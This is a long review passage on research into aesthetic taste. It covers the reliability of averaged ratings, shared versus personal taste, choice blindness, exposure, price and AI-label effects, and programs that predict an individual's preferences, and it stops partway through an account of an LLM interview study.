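### Why an average can be reliable when people disagree

Average ratings of facial attractiveness can be reliable, meaning that a new group of raters would produce almost the same averages, even when individuals disagree a great deal. Many researchers used to say that people largely agree about which faces are attractive, but according to Hönekopp, their evidence was that average ratings are very reliable.

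Brielmann and Pelli (2019) collected beauty ratings for *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* using OASIS, a public set of 900 photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. They recruited 757 people online, each of whom rated a quarter of the images. When the researchers repeatedly split the raters at random into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976, but the ratings of two individuals correlated at only about 0.40.

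A standard formula links the two figures. If n people rate the images and any two of them correlate at r, the reliability of their average is:

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Each half in the OASIS study contained between 52 and 184 people, depending on the images. When r is 0.40, the formula gives a reliability of 0.97 for 52 people and 0.99 for 184. Even when r is only 0.10, the average of 80 people's ratings has a reliability of 0.90. In Vienna, the average ratings of the paintings had a reliability of 0.92, although one woman's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.20.

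Averaging ratings across people cancels personal taste along with noise, because one person's unusual fondness for a painting offsets another's unusual dislike. A museum that asks a few hundred visitors to rate its paintings will learn very precisely what the average visitor thinks but much less about any particular visitor, and more ratings from other people will hardly help.

Brielmann and Pelli also asked 59 people to rate 45 images twice in one sitting. They concluded that shared taste made up 19% of the variation in beauty ratings, personal taste 58% and noise 23%. These figures probably make beauty look more personal than it is, because they come from squared correlations. In the model, the correlation between two raters is itself the shared portion of the variation in their ratings (0.19 for the Vienna paintings). Squaring it gives the portion of the variation in one person's ratings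 that can be predicted from another's, which is lower because the ratings used for the prediction also contain personal taste and noise.

Without squaring, shared taste makes up about 40% of the variation within each person's OASIS ratings, and personal taste makes up a little under half. Brielmann and Pelli also found that the images' average ratings alone explained 36% of the variation in individual ratings, which fits the 40% estimate better than the 19% one. Some of the personal portion may be memory, since people who rate an image twice in one sitting can repeat an answer they first gave by chance.

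### Descriptions of art and impressions of faces

People might disagree about which paintings they like but agree on how to describe them. Art critics often assume this when they call a picture warm, lively or aggressive. The designer August Endell claimed that each colour and form causes the same feeling in everyone. But Goethe thought red was cheerful, while the painter Franz Marc thought it was brutal.

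Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough?*, asked 50 art history students and 50 psychology students to rate abstract works by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter on 14 scales, in two sessions at least two days apart. The students mostly agreed on whether a work was warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad. On the other 11 scales, which included lively or still and like or dislike, personal responses outweighed shared ones. The students agreed even less about single lines and colours cut out of the works, so their agreement about whole works didn't simply come from fixed meanings of red or curved lines.

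The art history students knew far more about art, but this made no significant difference to how much they agreed. That is mild evidence against Hume's expectation that practice makes people agree more. But students are not Hume's ideal critics, and the study used only three complete works, which the researchers had chosen to be fairly similar.

Impressions of faces vary just as much in how widely people share them. Kramer and colleagues had groups of ten students rate 200 faces, with each group judging a single trait, and found that personal and shared judgement contributed about equally to ratings of trustworthiness and dominance. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) reports a study in which 99 people judged 120 faces. Shared judgement accounted for about 60% of the variation in ratings of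 how masculine or feminine a face looked, but less than 4% of the variation in ratings of trustworthiness.

The two results for trustworthiness differ widely. The small groups of ten may explain some of the gap, but the choice of faces may matter more. Kramer and colleagues used varied photographs of celebrities, some smiling and some not, and people tend to trust smiling faces. Albohn and colleagues used neutral faces from a standard database, which gave their raters fewer cues to agree on.

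### Twins, voices and films

Studies of other kinds of pictures mostly find the same order, with people agreeing least about art. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) reanalysed ratings by about 1,500 Australian twins. Stable differences between people, including how generously they rated, made up 69% of the variation in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. The researchers excluded anyone whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5, so these figures describe fairly consistent people.

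The twins' ratings also suggest that genes and family background explain only a little of which pictures a person prefers. Identical twins share almost all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds usually grow up together. The ratings of identical twins correlated at 0.64 on average, those of fraternal twins at 0.60, and those of unrelated people of the same sex and similar age at 0.54.

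Genes had more influence on how typical a person's taste was, meaning how closely their ratings followed everyone else's average. They explained about a third of the differences in typicality for faces and scenes, but none for abstract images. Inheriting a tendency to differ from the average doesn't mean inheriting a liking for particular pictures, because two equally untypical people can love different ones. *Dimensions of music use motivations* cites an estimate from twin research that genes explain 49 to 64% of the differences in people's self-reported sensitivity to music, but this sensitivity is how strongly people respond to music, not which pieces they like.

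One explanation for the disagreement about art is that faces and landscapes matter to everyone in similar ways, while paintings and buildings don't. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, tested whether this extends to sound. They recorded 22 trained singers performing the same material as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and speaking it as if to an adult and as if to a baby. They expected the 62 listeners to agree most about lullabies, which exist all over the world, and least about opera. But the listeners agreed about as much on opera as on lullabies, and less on pop.

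Taste in voices was mostly personal in every style, with a bi₁ between 0.59 and 0.75. The ratings were also noisy, with an average retest correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.71 for the Vienna paintings, so a single round would have been an even less reliable measure of a listener's taste.

*Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* describes models that use only a film's visual features to predict how beautiful viewers find it from moment to moment. A model trained on some viewers also predicted the ratings of others, but less well for *Loving Vincent*, an animation made from oil paintings, than for the nature documentary *Home*. This again suggests that people agree less about art, though two films are too few to show that this holds for films in general.

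### How long a taste lasts

In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017) asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank sets of eight paintings or photographs, and to rank them again two weeks later. Undergraduates were the most consistent, but each picture still moved by about one place on average, compared with 2.6 places for random rankings. The average shift was about two places for children under seven and 1.7 for elderly people. The comparison between ages is rough because each group contained only 9 to 16 people. Two weeks is also too short to capture slower changes in taste, such as coming to love an abstract painting, which might happen over a year.

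The longer studies that Pugach and colleagues review are even smaller and used plain shapes instead of art. Nine adults' preferences among geometric shapes correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7 over five months, and four adults' preferences among rectangles were fairly consistent over two years. These results suggest that some visual preferences last much longer than a week, but they are weak evidence about paintings.

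People might also repeat their ratings because they remember their earlier ones. Studies of people with Alzheimer's disease suggest that this isn't the main reason. These people remembered the pictures much worse than healthy people of the same age, but their preferences were about as stable for most kinds of picture. In one study, photographs of faces were an exception.

### How the choice of items and raters changes the answer

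The share of taste that is personal depends on what people are rating. Hönekopp showed this by recalculating the index for different selections of the same faces. The figures below are averages over the three experiments.

| Faces included | Shared taste | Personal taste | bi₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with middling average ratings | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| All | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Only those with the highest and lowest averages | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

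Shared taste was almost ten times as large for the most varied selection as for the least varied, while personal taste hardly changed. Leder and colleagues anticipated this and chose paintings that people in a trial had liked to very different degrees. If a museum displayed only masterpieces, its visitors' tastes might appear almost entirely personal, because the museum would already have removed the paintings that nearly everyone dislikes. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* reports a common finding that individual differences explain at least half the variation in aesthetic judgements, but such figures apply only to the kinds of things that people rated.

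Estimates of individual differences in taste also depend on who the raters are. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. In one, 553 people rated works from a collection of nearly 12,000. Most leaned towards figurative art and 28% towards abstract art, but they formed a continuum rather than two separate groups. When 129 students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same artworks, individual differences were much smaller, and having fewer raters or fewer ratings did not explain the drop. Higashi could not determine whether the cause was culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale. The Vienna results come from an even narrower group, young women who knew little about art. They looked at each unfamiliar painting for a few seconds, whereas Hume recommended calm and repeated attention.

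Higashi also points out that measuring the size of personal taste does not show what form it takes. Suppose that three paintings get average ratings of 3, 4 and 5. One visitor always gives them 2, 4 and 6, and another always gives them 5, 4 and 3. The index counts both visitors' departures from the average as personal taste, although the first ranks the paintings in the same order as the average and the second reverses it. In the datasets on faces, people mostly agreed on which end of each feature was better and differed mainly in how much weight they gave to features. Some of the 553 art raters had the opposite preference from the majority. A museum that recommends pictures by their average ratings will serve visitors with milder or stronger versions of the usual preferences fairly well, but it will recommend the wrong pictures to visitors with the opposite preferences.

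### Stable biases

Repeated ratings are no better than repeated choices at exposing a stable bias, so the model may count the bias as taste. The model sorts influences by whether they repeat and whether people share them, regardless of whether they relate to what a person values.

| What happens | Where the model puts it |
|---|---|
| Everyone rates a painting higher because the artist is famous | Shared taste |
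| One visitor always rates a portrait higher because it looks like a favourite aunt | Personal taste |
| One visitor gives everything high numbers out of politeness | Rater, which only bi₂ counts as taste |
| One visitor comes to love an abstract painting between the two rounds | Error |

The last row puts real changes in what someone likes in the same category as accidental ratings. A third or fourth round could help separate them, since a lasting change would show up again. But to find out how much the artist's name matters, researchers have to change the name while keeping the painting the same.

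## Experiments that change choices without changing the work

To find out whether something other than the work affects people's choices, researchers keep the picture, song or wine the same and change something around it. For example, an experimenter can show a famous painter's name to half the visitors and hide it from the rest. If visitors are assigned at random, the two groups should have similar tastes, so a large difference between their choices must come from the name.

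Suppose that visitors pick a print more often when it carries a famous name. The experiment doesn't show why. The name may have biased their choice without making them value the print more, perhaps because they wanted to avoid looking ignorant. It may have changed their preference, so that they now enjoy the print more. Or it may have given them information relevant to something they already cared about, such as owning a work by that painter. Someone buying a print for one of these visitors should ignore the name if it only biased the choice, and take it into account if it gave the visitor relevant information. If the name changed the visitor's preference, the buyer has to decide whether to go by the old preference or the new one.

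### Other people's choices

The Dresden Madonna became famous only once, so nobody can check whether it would have become famous again if history had gone a little differently. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts got round this problem by letting the popularity of the same 48 songs develop several times, separately. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars, and download any they wanted.

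The site assigned each newcomer at random to one of two conditions. People in the first condition saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site divided people in the second among eight "worlds" and showed them the same names, along with how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

In all eight worlds, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than among people who chose independently. The worlds also differed in which songs became hits, more than random groups of independent choosers did. The independent choosers' most downloaded songs rarely did badly in any world, and their least downloaded songs rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

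Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. The layout may explain part of the increase, since some people may pick a song because it is at the top of the list.

Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the experiment with a quite different pool of participants and got similar results. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a further version with 12,207 participants, inverted the true ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

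A download count could affect which songs people try and what they think of a song once they have heard it. Someone with half an hour and 48 unknown songs has good reason to start with the ones other people liked, so the count is useful for choosing what to play. But a listener may never play an unpopular song they would have loved, and their downloads will then be a poor record of their taste, even if the count has not changed their opinion of any song they heard.

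If the count affects people after they have heard the song, its effect is harder to interpret. Some may doubt their own judgment, and others may enjoy a song more because many people know it. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent choosers. This is sensible for the experiment, but it assumes that people's true taste is the one they form without others. Someone who values music partly as something to share would reject that normative assumption.

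### Choices people did not make

Experimenters can also change what people believe they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked for the reasons behind the choice. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. The researchers call people's failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

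*Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) tested whether this happens outside the laboratory, using a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket. The experimenters asked 180 shoppers to choose between two jams and between two teas, then to taste or smell the chosen one again and explain the choice. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so the experimenter could turn them over and serve the rejected product. The experimenter made this swap once for each shopper, with either the jam or the tea.

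| What the experimenter swapped | Swaps noticed at once | Swaps noticed by any measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 13% | 26% |
| Jam | 14% | 33% |
| Tea | 14% | 32% |

The last column includes people who said afterwards that they had noticed. For jam and tea, it also includes shoppers who only remarked that the sample seemed stronger, weaker or sweeter the second time. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half of the swaps. Half of the shoppers knew they would take home the product they chose, which Hall and colleagues expected to make them more attentive. Knowing this made no difference for jam, and for tea these shoppers noticed only 20% of the swaps, compared with 46% for the other shoppers.

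The shoppers may still have had preferences. They noticed the swap more often with the least similar pair of products than with the most similar one. Those who noticed a jam swap had also rated the two jams further apart, as we would expect if stronger preferences are harder to overturn, although the researchers found no such pattern for tea. Many may have had a mild preference and not paid much attention to the second spoonful.

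The experiments are stronger evidence about the reasons people give. In the study of faces, people were as confident, detailed and emotional when explaining choices they hadn't made as when explaining choices they had. Some praised a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as the woman's smile when the picture they were holding showed a solemn woman. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of what caused a choice, though some explanations are accurate.

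In a later experiment, reported in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) found that people rated a rejected face more highly once they believed they had chosen it, and were more likely to pick it when they saw the pair again. They may have come to find the face more attractive, or they may have been trying to stay consistent with a choice they thought they had made.

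### Seeing a work many times

People often come to like things simply because they have encountered them before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Cutting (2003) suggested that this helps famous paintings stay famous. The painter Gustave Caillebotte collected works by Impressionist friends such as Monet and Renoir and left them to the French state when he died in 1894. The state took about half. Cutting paired 66 works from the collection with similar ones by the same artists, then searched Cornell University's libraries for reproductions of all 132 and found 4,232 in 980 books.

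Adults tended to prefer whichever picture of a pair appeared in more books, but children did not. This fits the exposure theory, since children have had less time to see the pictures. It also fits the theory that publishers choose better pictures and adults are better than children at judging quality. Preferences did not depend on whose collection a picture had belonged to.

To distinguish between the two theories, Cutting changed how often people saw the pictures. At the start of 21 lectures on perception, students saw a few slides of paintings for about two seconds each, without comment. Across the lectures, the less published picture in each of 51 pairs appeared four times and the more published one appeared once. At a later lecture, 116 students chose the picture they liked better in each pair. They picked the more published one 48% of the time, compared with 57% for an earlier class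 that had not seen the slides.

A few extra seconds of viewing should not have mattered if students had been judging quality alone. The preference for the more published picture fell in 41 of the pairs, so the result doesn't depend on just a few. But Cutting compared two classes from different years and did not assign students to them at random. The slides also removed a modest preference without creating a clear opposite one, so exposure may be only one of several reasons why people like famous paintings.

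The philosopher Aaron Meskin and colleagues pointed out that every painting in Cutting's experiment was good, so they tested whether people would also come to like bad ones. Over seven weeks of classes, they showed students landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whose work many critics despise, showing some pictures more often than others. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), the 57 students then rated 60 images on a 10-point scale. They liked a Kinkade less the more often they had seen it.

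Accounts of the experiment differ on Millais. In the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, which gives the number of students as over 100, including a control group, a member of the team says that exposure made people like Millais more. According to the Tennessee account, his ratings did not change significantly. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), summarizing their own work in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, say only that liking for Millais did not fall as it did for Kinkade. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can tire of some paintings, but much weaker evidence that they come to like good paintings more with exposure.

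Meskin compares the Kinkade paintings to a badly made ale that seems fine at the first sip but undrinkable after a few glasses. On this view, the students learned to see the garish colours and stale imagery, much as Hume expected people to tire of showy works. Exposure would then inform people's judgement of a painting rather than bias it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science* (2022) says that having seen a painting many times is no reason to think it good, but may be a reason to trust one's judgement of it.

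However, two painters are too few to show that quality made the difference. Students might tire faster of bright colours, or of pictures that look alike, regardless of their quality. Meskin and colleagues also report that they considered using Armen Eloyan's crude-looking paintings in later experiments, but rejected the paintings because they had come to like them. If researchers leave out every supposedly bad painting that people come to like, their experiments can only confirm that bad art doesn't grow on people.

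Other experiments suggest that exposure sometimes raises liking and sometimes lowers it. One explanation, from *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, is that liking tends to rise when people first just look at the pictures and rate them later, and to fall when they have to judge the same pictures repeatedly. This can't explain every case, because *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* found nearly the reverse for some difficult portraits. Viewers with little experience of art came to like these portraits more after evaluating them repeatedly, but not after merely becoming familiar with them. The effects can also be small. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, people gave works they had seen in an earlier session an average rating of 3.4, and new works 3.2.

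Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring (2017), in *Taste in Art*, found that people rated certain abstract paintings higher after a lecture with images of stained tissue under a microscope. A lecture on art history raised the ratings of all the works, and a lecture on the history of a town, with no pictures, raised none. The tissue images contained no information about who made the paintings or how well, so their effect is hard to explain as people learning about the paintings themselves. The images may have trained people to notice patterns of colour, which would be a small step towards Hume's delicacy, or they may just have made similar patterns feel familiar.

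### Giving reasons

Asking people to explain their taste can also change what they choose. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Some posters were reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and others were humorous. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Of the students who gave reasons, 36% took a humorous poster, compared with 5% of the others. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

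Wilson and colleagues propose that people mention whatever is easiest to put into words and then choose to match what they have said. It is easier to explain a joke than the appeal of a pond full of water lilies. The study was small, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Its advantage over most experiments on taste is that the researchers asked the students again after they had lived with their choice.

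The students' later satisfaction suggests that giving reasons led some of them away from what they would enjoy. Calling this a bias assumes that they were trying to choose what they would enjoy over the following weeks. A student who wanted to amuse visitors on the first day might have chosen well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should learn people's reasons as well as their preferences. The finding complicates this proposal, because asking for a reason may change the preference it is meant to explain.

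### Prices and makers' names

Price can affect how much people enjoy a wine, as well as whether they buy it. Hilke Plassmann and colleagues, in *Marketing Actions Can Modulate Neural Representations of Experienced Pleasantness* (2008), gave 20 people sips of wine in a brain scanner and told them a price for each. They served one $90 wine twice, once with its true price and once as a $10 wine. People rated it more pleasant when it was priced at $90, and a part of the brain whose activity usually rises with reported pleasure was more active. When the same people tasted the wines weeks later without prices, the difference disappeared.

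The scans make it less likely that people were only being polite about expensive wine, though activity in that region could also reflect what they expected to taste. A price is reasonable evidence of quality before the first sip, but it adds little to what someone knows about the taste afterward. Still, if the drinker really enjoyed the wine more, it is hard to call that enjoyment a mistake. Buying the $90 bottle for a blind tasting would more clearly be a mistake, because nobody there will know what it cost.

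People usually think less of a work when it is labeled as made by AI. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures labeled at random as "human-created" or "AI-created". People rated the pictures labeled "human-created" higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. A second study repeated this result and found that the label's effect on liking and beauty depended on how much effort and story people saw in the picture.

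More recently, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans tested creative writing in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Across 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people, readers rated a text about 6% lower on average when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it. The penalty was small but consistent, and none of the ways the researchers tried to reduce it worked reliably.

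Whether the lower rating is a bias depends on what the reader wants from the text. If someone wants a clever rhyme, it shouldn't matter who wrote it, and a lower rating looks like prejudice. But someone who reads a poem about grief to learn how another person bore it loses part of what they valued when they learn that AI wrote it. A 6% average could include readers of both kinds, and some who like a work better when AI made it.

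### Forgery

Forgery is the hardest case because the label can change while the work stays the same. In the 1930s, the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren sold new paintings as lost works by Vermeer, and leading experts admired them. A visitor might love one of these paintings, then stop caring about it after learning who painted it. The picture looks the same both times, so the artist's name must have influenced at least one of the two responses.

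People who think only a picture's appearance matters will say the visitor should have ignored the name both times. They can argue that if nobody could see anything wrong with the painting before, nothing is wrong with how it looks now. On this view, the visitor's choices in a room without labels would be the most reliable record of their taste.

However, people value many things partly for their history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gift from a loved one. Someone who loses it may not want an identical replacement, and few people would call that an error. Knowing a painting's history can also help someone understand it. An artist may work carefully to make a picture look haphazard, and the viewer may need a lecture or a book to find that out. Hiding the label could then make the viewer's choice less informed.

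Irvin (2007) argues in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* that an undetected forgery harms people's understanding of other works. People improve their judgement by comparing works and learning how they are historically related. If they believe a forged Vermeer is real, they may look for its qualities in the real Vermeers and misjudge those too. This gives even someone who cares mainly about how paintings look a reason to want to know which ones are forged, but it doesn't tell them how much less they should like a forgery.

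The Dresden Madonna suggests that who made a picture can matter to some reasons for liking it and not to others. The painting is Sarburgh's copy of a composition by Holbein. A visitor who learns this can still admire Holbein for the arrangement of the figures. One who admired the handling of the paint as Holbein's own was mistaken, and one who simply liked the colours has learned nothing relevant to them. All three might have picked the same Madonna, and a record of their picks would not show which of them should reconsider.

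### Testing whether an influence is a bias

One possible test is whether the effect lasts. The effect of the wine's price disappeared in a later tasting without prices, while Cutting's students were still affected by slides they had seen 12 to 84 days earlier. A passing effect is a poor basis for choosing a picture for someone's living room. But a bias can last a lifetime, such as a fondness for portraits that look like a favourite aunt, and some real pleasures are brief. Treating the lasting preference as the true one assumes that what people want later matters more than what they want now, which seems reasonable for furniture but less so for a concert.

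Another test is to tell people about the influence and see whether they change their minds. This works best when the influence is a false belief. A drinker who learns that the $10 and $90 wines came from the same bottle can correct the belief, and a shopper who learns about the jars can ask for the other jam. The test works less well for exposure. If we tell Cutting's students that they like a picture partly because it appeared on four slides, they have no false belief to correct, and they may like the picture as much as before. If they do, we still don't know whether their liking is a bias they can't get rid of or a new preference.

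Someone also has to decide which facts to disclose. Suppose we tell a visitor that the painter of a favourite landscape was cruel to his children, and the visitor stops liking it. We could say that the old preference depended on ignorance, or that the new one depends on something irrelevant to the picture. Hume would have chosen the second explanation, since he counted feelings about an author as prejudice. More information brings a person closer to their true preference only if it is relevant, and the experiment can't show which information is relevant.

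The most direct way to tell whether an influence is a bias or a reason is to ask whether the person endorses it. Most people would not want a hidden card trick to decide which face they find attractive, but a collector will readily say that they care who painted a picture. This test allows for differences between people, because the same label could be a bias for one buyer and a reason for another.

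The influences that affect choices can also affect the answers. Johansson and colleagues' participants confidently explained choices they had never made, and Wilson's students chose differently after giving reasons. The wording of the question may also affect the answer, as it can when AI companies collect judgements from annotators. A researcher can reduce these problems by describing the influence before asking, giving people time to think, and asking again on another day.

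Relying on even a sincere and stable answer requires the normative assumption that people's opinions about their own tastes outrank the tastes themselves. The visitor who loves the kitten postcard might say, after careful thought, that its sweetness is a trick and that they would rather not be moved by it. The postcard's charm would then count as a bias under the endorsement test. A friend who acted on that answer would buy the visitor something else, even though the visitor might keep looking at the kitten every morning.

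## Predicting one person's taste

A program can try to predict a visitor's next choice even when nobody can say which of the visitor's choices were biased. The visitor rates or compares some pictures, and the program fits a model to the answers and uses it to predict the visitor's answers for other pictures. Researchers leave these test pictures out of the training data because a program could reproduce the training answers just by storing them.

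People share some of their tastes, so a program that predicts each item's average rating will do fairly well for almost anyone. To find out whether a program has learned anything about a particular person, researchers have to compare it with one that uses only other people's ratings.

### Paintings as weighted lists of features

In *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020) used a short list of features to try to predict how much people would like paintings. Seven people at the California Institute of Technology each rated about 1,000 paintings on a four-point scale, and 1,359 people online each rated about 60. The paintings included impressionist, cubist and abstract works, as well as colour fields, which are mostly large areas of colour.

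The researchers described each painting with 13 numbers. Nine were fairly simple visual properties, such as the contrast in brightness and the size of the largest area. The other four were whether the painting was concrete or abstract, dynamic or still, hot or cold, and positive or negative in mood. For these, they averaged the judgements of 13 people who knew about art. The model is a weighted sum:

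predicted liking = constant + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + w₁₃ × feature₁₃

Each weight w measures how much a feature raises or lowers a person's liking. A visitor who loves recognisable scenes would have a large positive weight on concreteness, and one who prefers colour fields would have a negative weight.

The model predicted the ratings of each of the seven people in the laboratory better than chance, whether the weights came from that person's own ratings, the other six people's, or the online volunteers'. It also worked within each genre, so its accuracy didn't come only from most people preferring impressionism to cubism. Weights learned from paintings helped to predict how 382 new people rated photographs, and weights learned from photographs helped to predict ratings of paintings.

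Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues (2023) report in *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks* that the model explained about 20% of the variation in ratings. A neural network that learned from the images themselves, without the list of features, explained 16.4%. The 20% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between predicted and actual ratings. If both follow a bell curve, the model will correctly pick the better-liked of two random paintings about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Caltech magazine's *The Art of Predicting Tastes in Art* (2021) calls such predictions accurate, which overstates how well they work.

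Shared taste explains only 10 to 20% of the stable variation in ratings of art, according to Vessel and colleagues. This limits how well a model can predict ratings if it uses the same weights for everyone. Vessel and colleagues argue that the limit applies to every model based on a picture's own properties, but a model that learns different weights for each person can avoid it. For example, a program can learn from a visitor's ratings that they like abstract art, and apply this to new pictures. Such tastes can be very consistent. In the collection of nearly 12,000 artworks that Higashi reanalysed, people's preference for abstract over figurative art in one half of the works correlated at 0.96 with their preference in the other half.

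Iigaya and colleagues sorted the online volunteers by their weights into three groups: those who preferred scenery and impressionism (78%), abstract art and colour fields (15%), or dynamic pictures such as cubist works (7%). The groups are only a rough guide, because 60 ratings are few for estimating a person's 13 weights, and Higashi found a continuum of tastes instead of separate groups. John O'Doherty, who ran the laboratory, says in Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art* that the method did not explain the preferences unique to an individual. He suggests that these may depend on what a painting means to someone or on their past experiences.

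### Learning from comparisons

Many people find it easier to say which of two paintings they prefer than to give each one a number. Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, tested how much a program can learn from comparisons alone. Their neural network gives each painting a score. During training, it pays a penalty unless the preferred painting leads by at least 1 point:

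penalty = the larger of 0 and 1 − (score of preferred painting − score of other painting)

If the preferred painting's score is 0.4 higher than the other's, the penalty is 0.6, and training adjusts the network to widen the gap. As in the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between the two scores matters.

Bethi and colleagues trained the network on comparisons they generated from five people's ratings of 477 paintings, not on choices people made directly. They treated the higher-rated painting in each pair as the preferred one and skipped ties. For each type of painting, the network trained on about 140 works and predicted the ratings of the other 99 or so. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

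| Rating to predict | One person's, from their own ratings | One person's, from their own comparisons (10 per painting) | One person's, from the other four people's ratings | The average of all five people, from average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, abstract paintings | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Liking, abstract paintings | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Beauty, representational paintings | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
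| Liking, representational paintings | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The program learned slightly less from comparisons than from ratings. Its accuracy fell much more when it predicted an individual's ratings instead of the average, because averaging cancels both noise and personal taste. It predicted a person's beauty ratings of representational paintings better from other people's ratings than from their own. A person's own ratings reflect their personal taste, but they are noisier than an average of four people's ratings, and 140 ratings were too few to make up for the noise.

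Bethi and colleagues conclude that predicting an individual's taste isn't feasible with their data and methods. They blame noise and the small number of ratings. But without repeated ratings, we can't tell how much of the failure came from the program and how much came from noise that no program could have predicted.

They also timed five people doing both tasks. A comparison took 10.7 seconds on average and a rating took 27.3 seconds. This doesn't make comparisons the quicker way to teach a program one person's taste, because the program needed up to ten comparisons per painting. At these speeds, a visitor could rate 140 paintings in about an hour, but would need more than four hours to make 1,400 comparisons. (The saving that Bethi and colleagues calculate assumes that five people rate every painting.)

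Comparisons generated from one set of ratings also never contradict each other, but a real visitor may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons can contain much of the information in ratings, but not how well a program would learn from people's actual comparisons.

### What the picture leaves out

A program can't tell by analysing a portrait that a visitor loves it because it looks like a favourite aunt. To test how much such personal connections matter, Vessel and colleagues asked 33 people to rate 148 artworks for how much each one moved them, and then for how much it related to their experiences or identity. People found the personally relevant works more appealing, and 208 people online showed the same pattern.

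Those people might have called a work relevant because they already liked it. For a second experiment, the researchers therefore made personally relevant pictures themselves. They chose photographs that reflected each participant's memories, interests or identity, and used a neural network to redraw them in the style of existing artworks. The 45 participants liked the pictures made for them more than similar pictures with no personal connection, and about as much as works by human artists. This is good evidence that some taste that looks unpredictable depends on facts about the viewer.

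A program can use words to describe more of what a picture shows. The blog post *Aesthetics are Semantically Linear* (Gilley, 2025) describes giving a language model that can process images a few photographs someone liked and a few they disliked, and asking it for a phrase that separates the two groups. Another model scores how well the phrase fits every photograph, and the program keeps the phrase if it improves predictions of the person's preferences. With five to ten phrases per person, the predicted order of the photographs correlated at 0.75 with the person's own order, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier method Gilley lists.

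For one person, the phrase "scenic or aesthetically pleasing subjects" could raise a photograph's predicted rating by up to 1.67 points, and "amateurish or snapshot quality" could lower it by 1.21. To apply the first phrase, the language model has to judge something close to whether the photograph is beautiful, so some of the accuracy probably comes from shared taste, even though the program chose the phrases for one person.

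### Interviewing people about their taste

In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) added interviews by a language model as a direct source of information about each viewer. They recruited 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men. Each person rated the same 300 photographs of people, animals, scenery, buildings and plants from 1 to 5, in half-point steps. The researchers used 255 photographs for training and the other 45 for testing.

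After rating the photographs, each person answered 35 questions in a text chat. The questions covered the subjects and stories the person liked in pictures, the emotions pictures caused, and the person's general likes and dislikes. One language model asked the questions while another analysed the answers and suggested what to explore next.

The researchers then built two programs for each person. The image-only program is a neural network trained first to predict average ratings in a large public dataset, and then on the person's own ratings. The full system adds features described in words. A language model uses the interview and the photographs with the largest prediction errors to propose descriptions that might explain the person's ratings. Another model scores how well each description fits each photograph, and a statistical model combines these scores with the image-only prediction.

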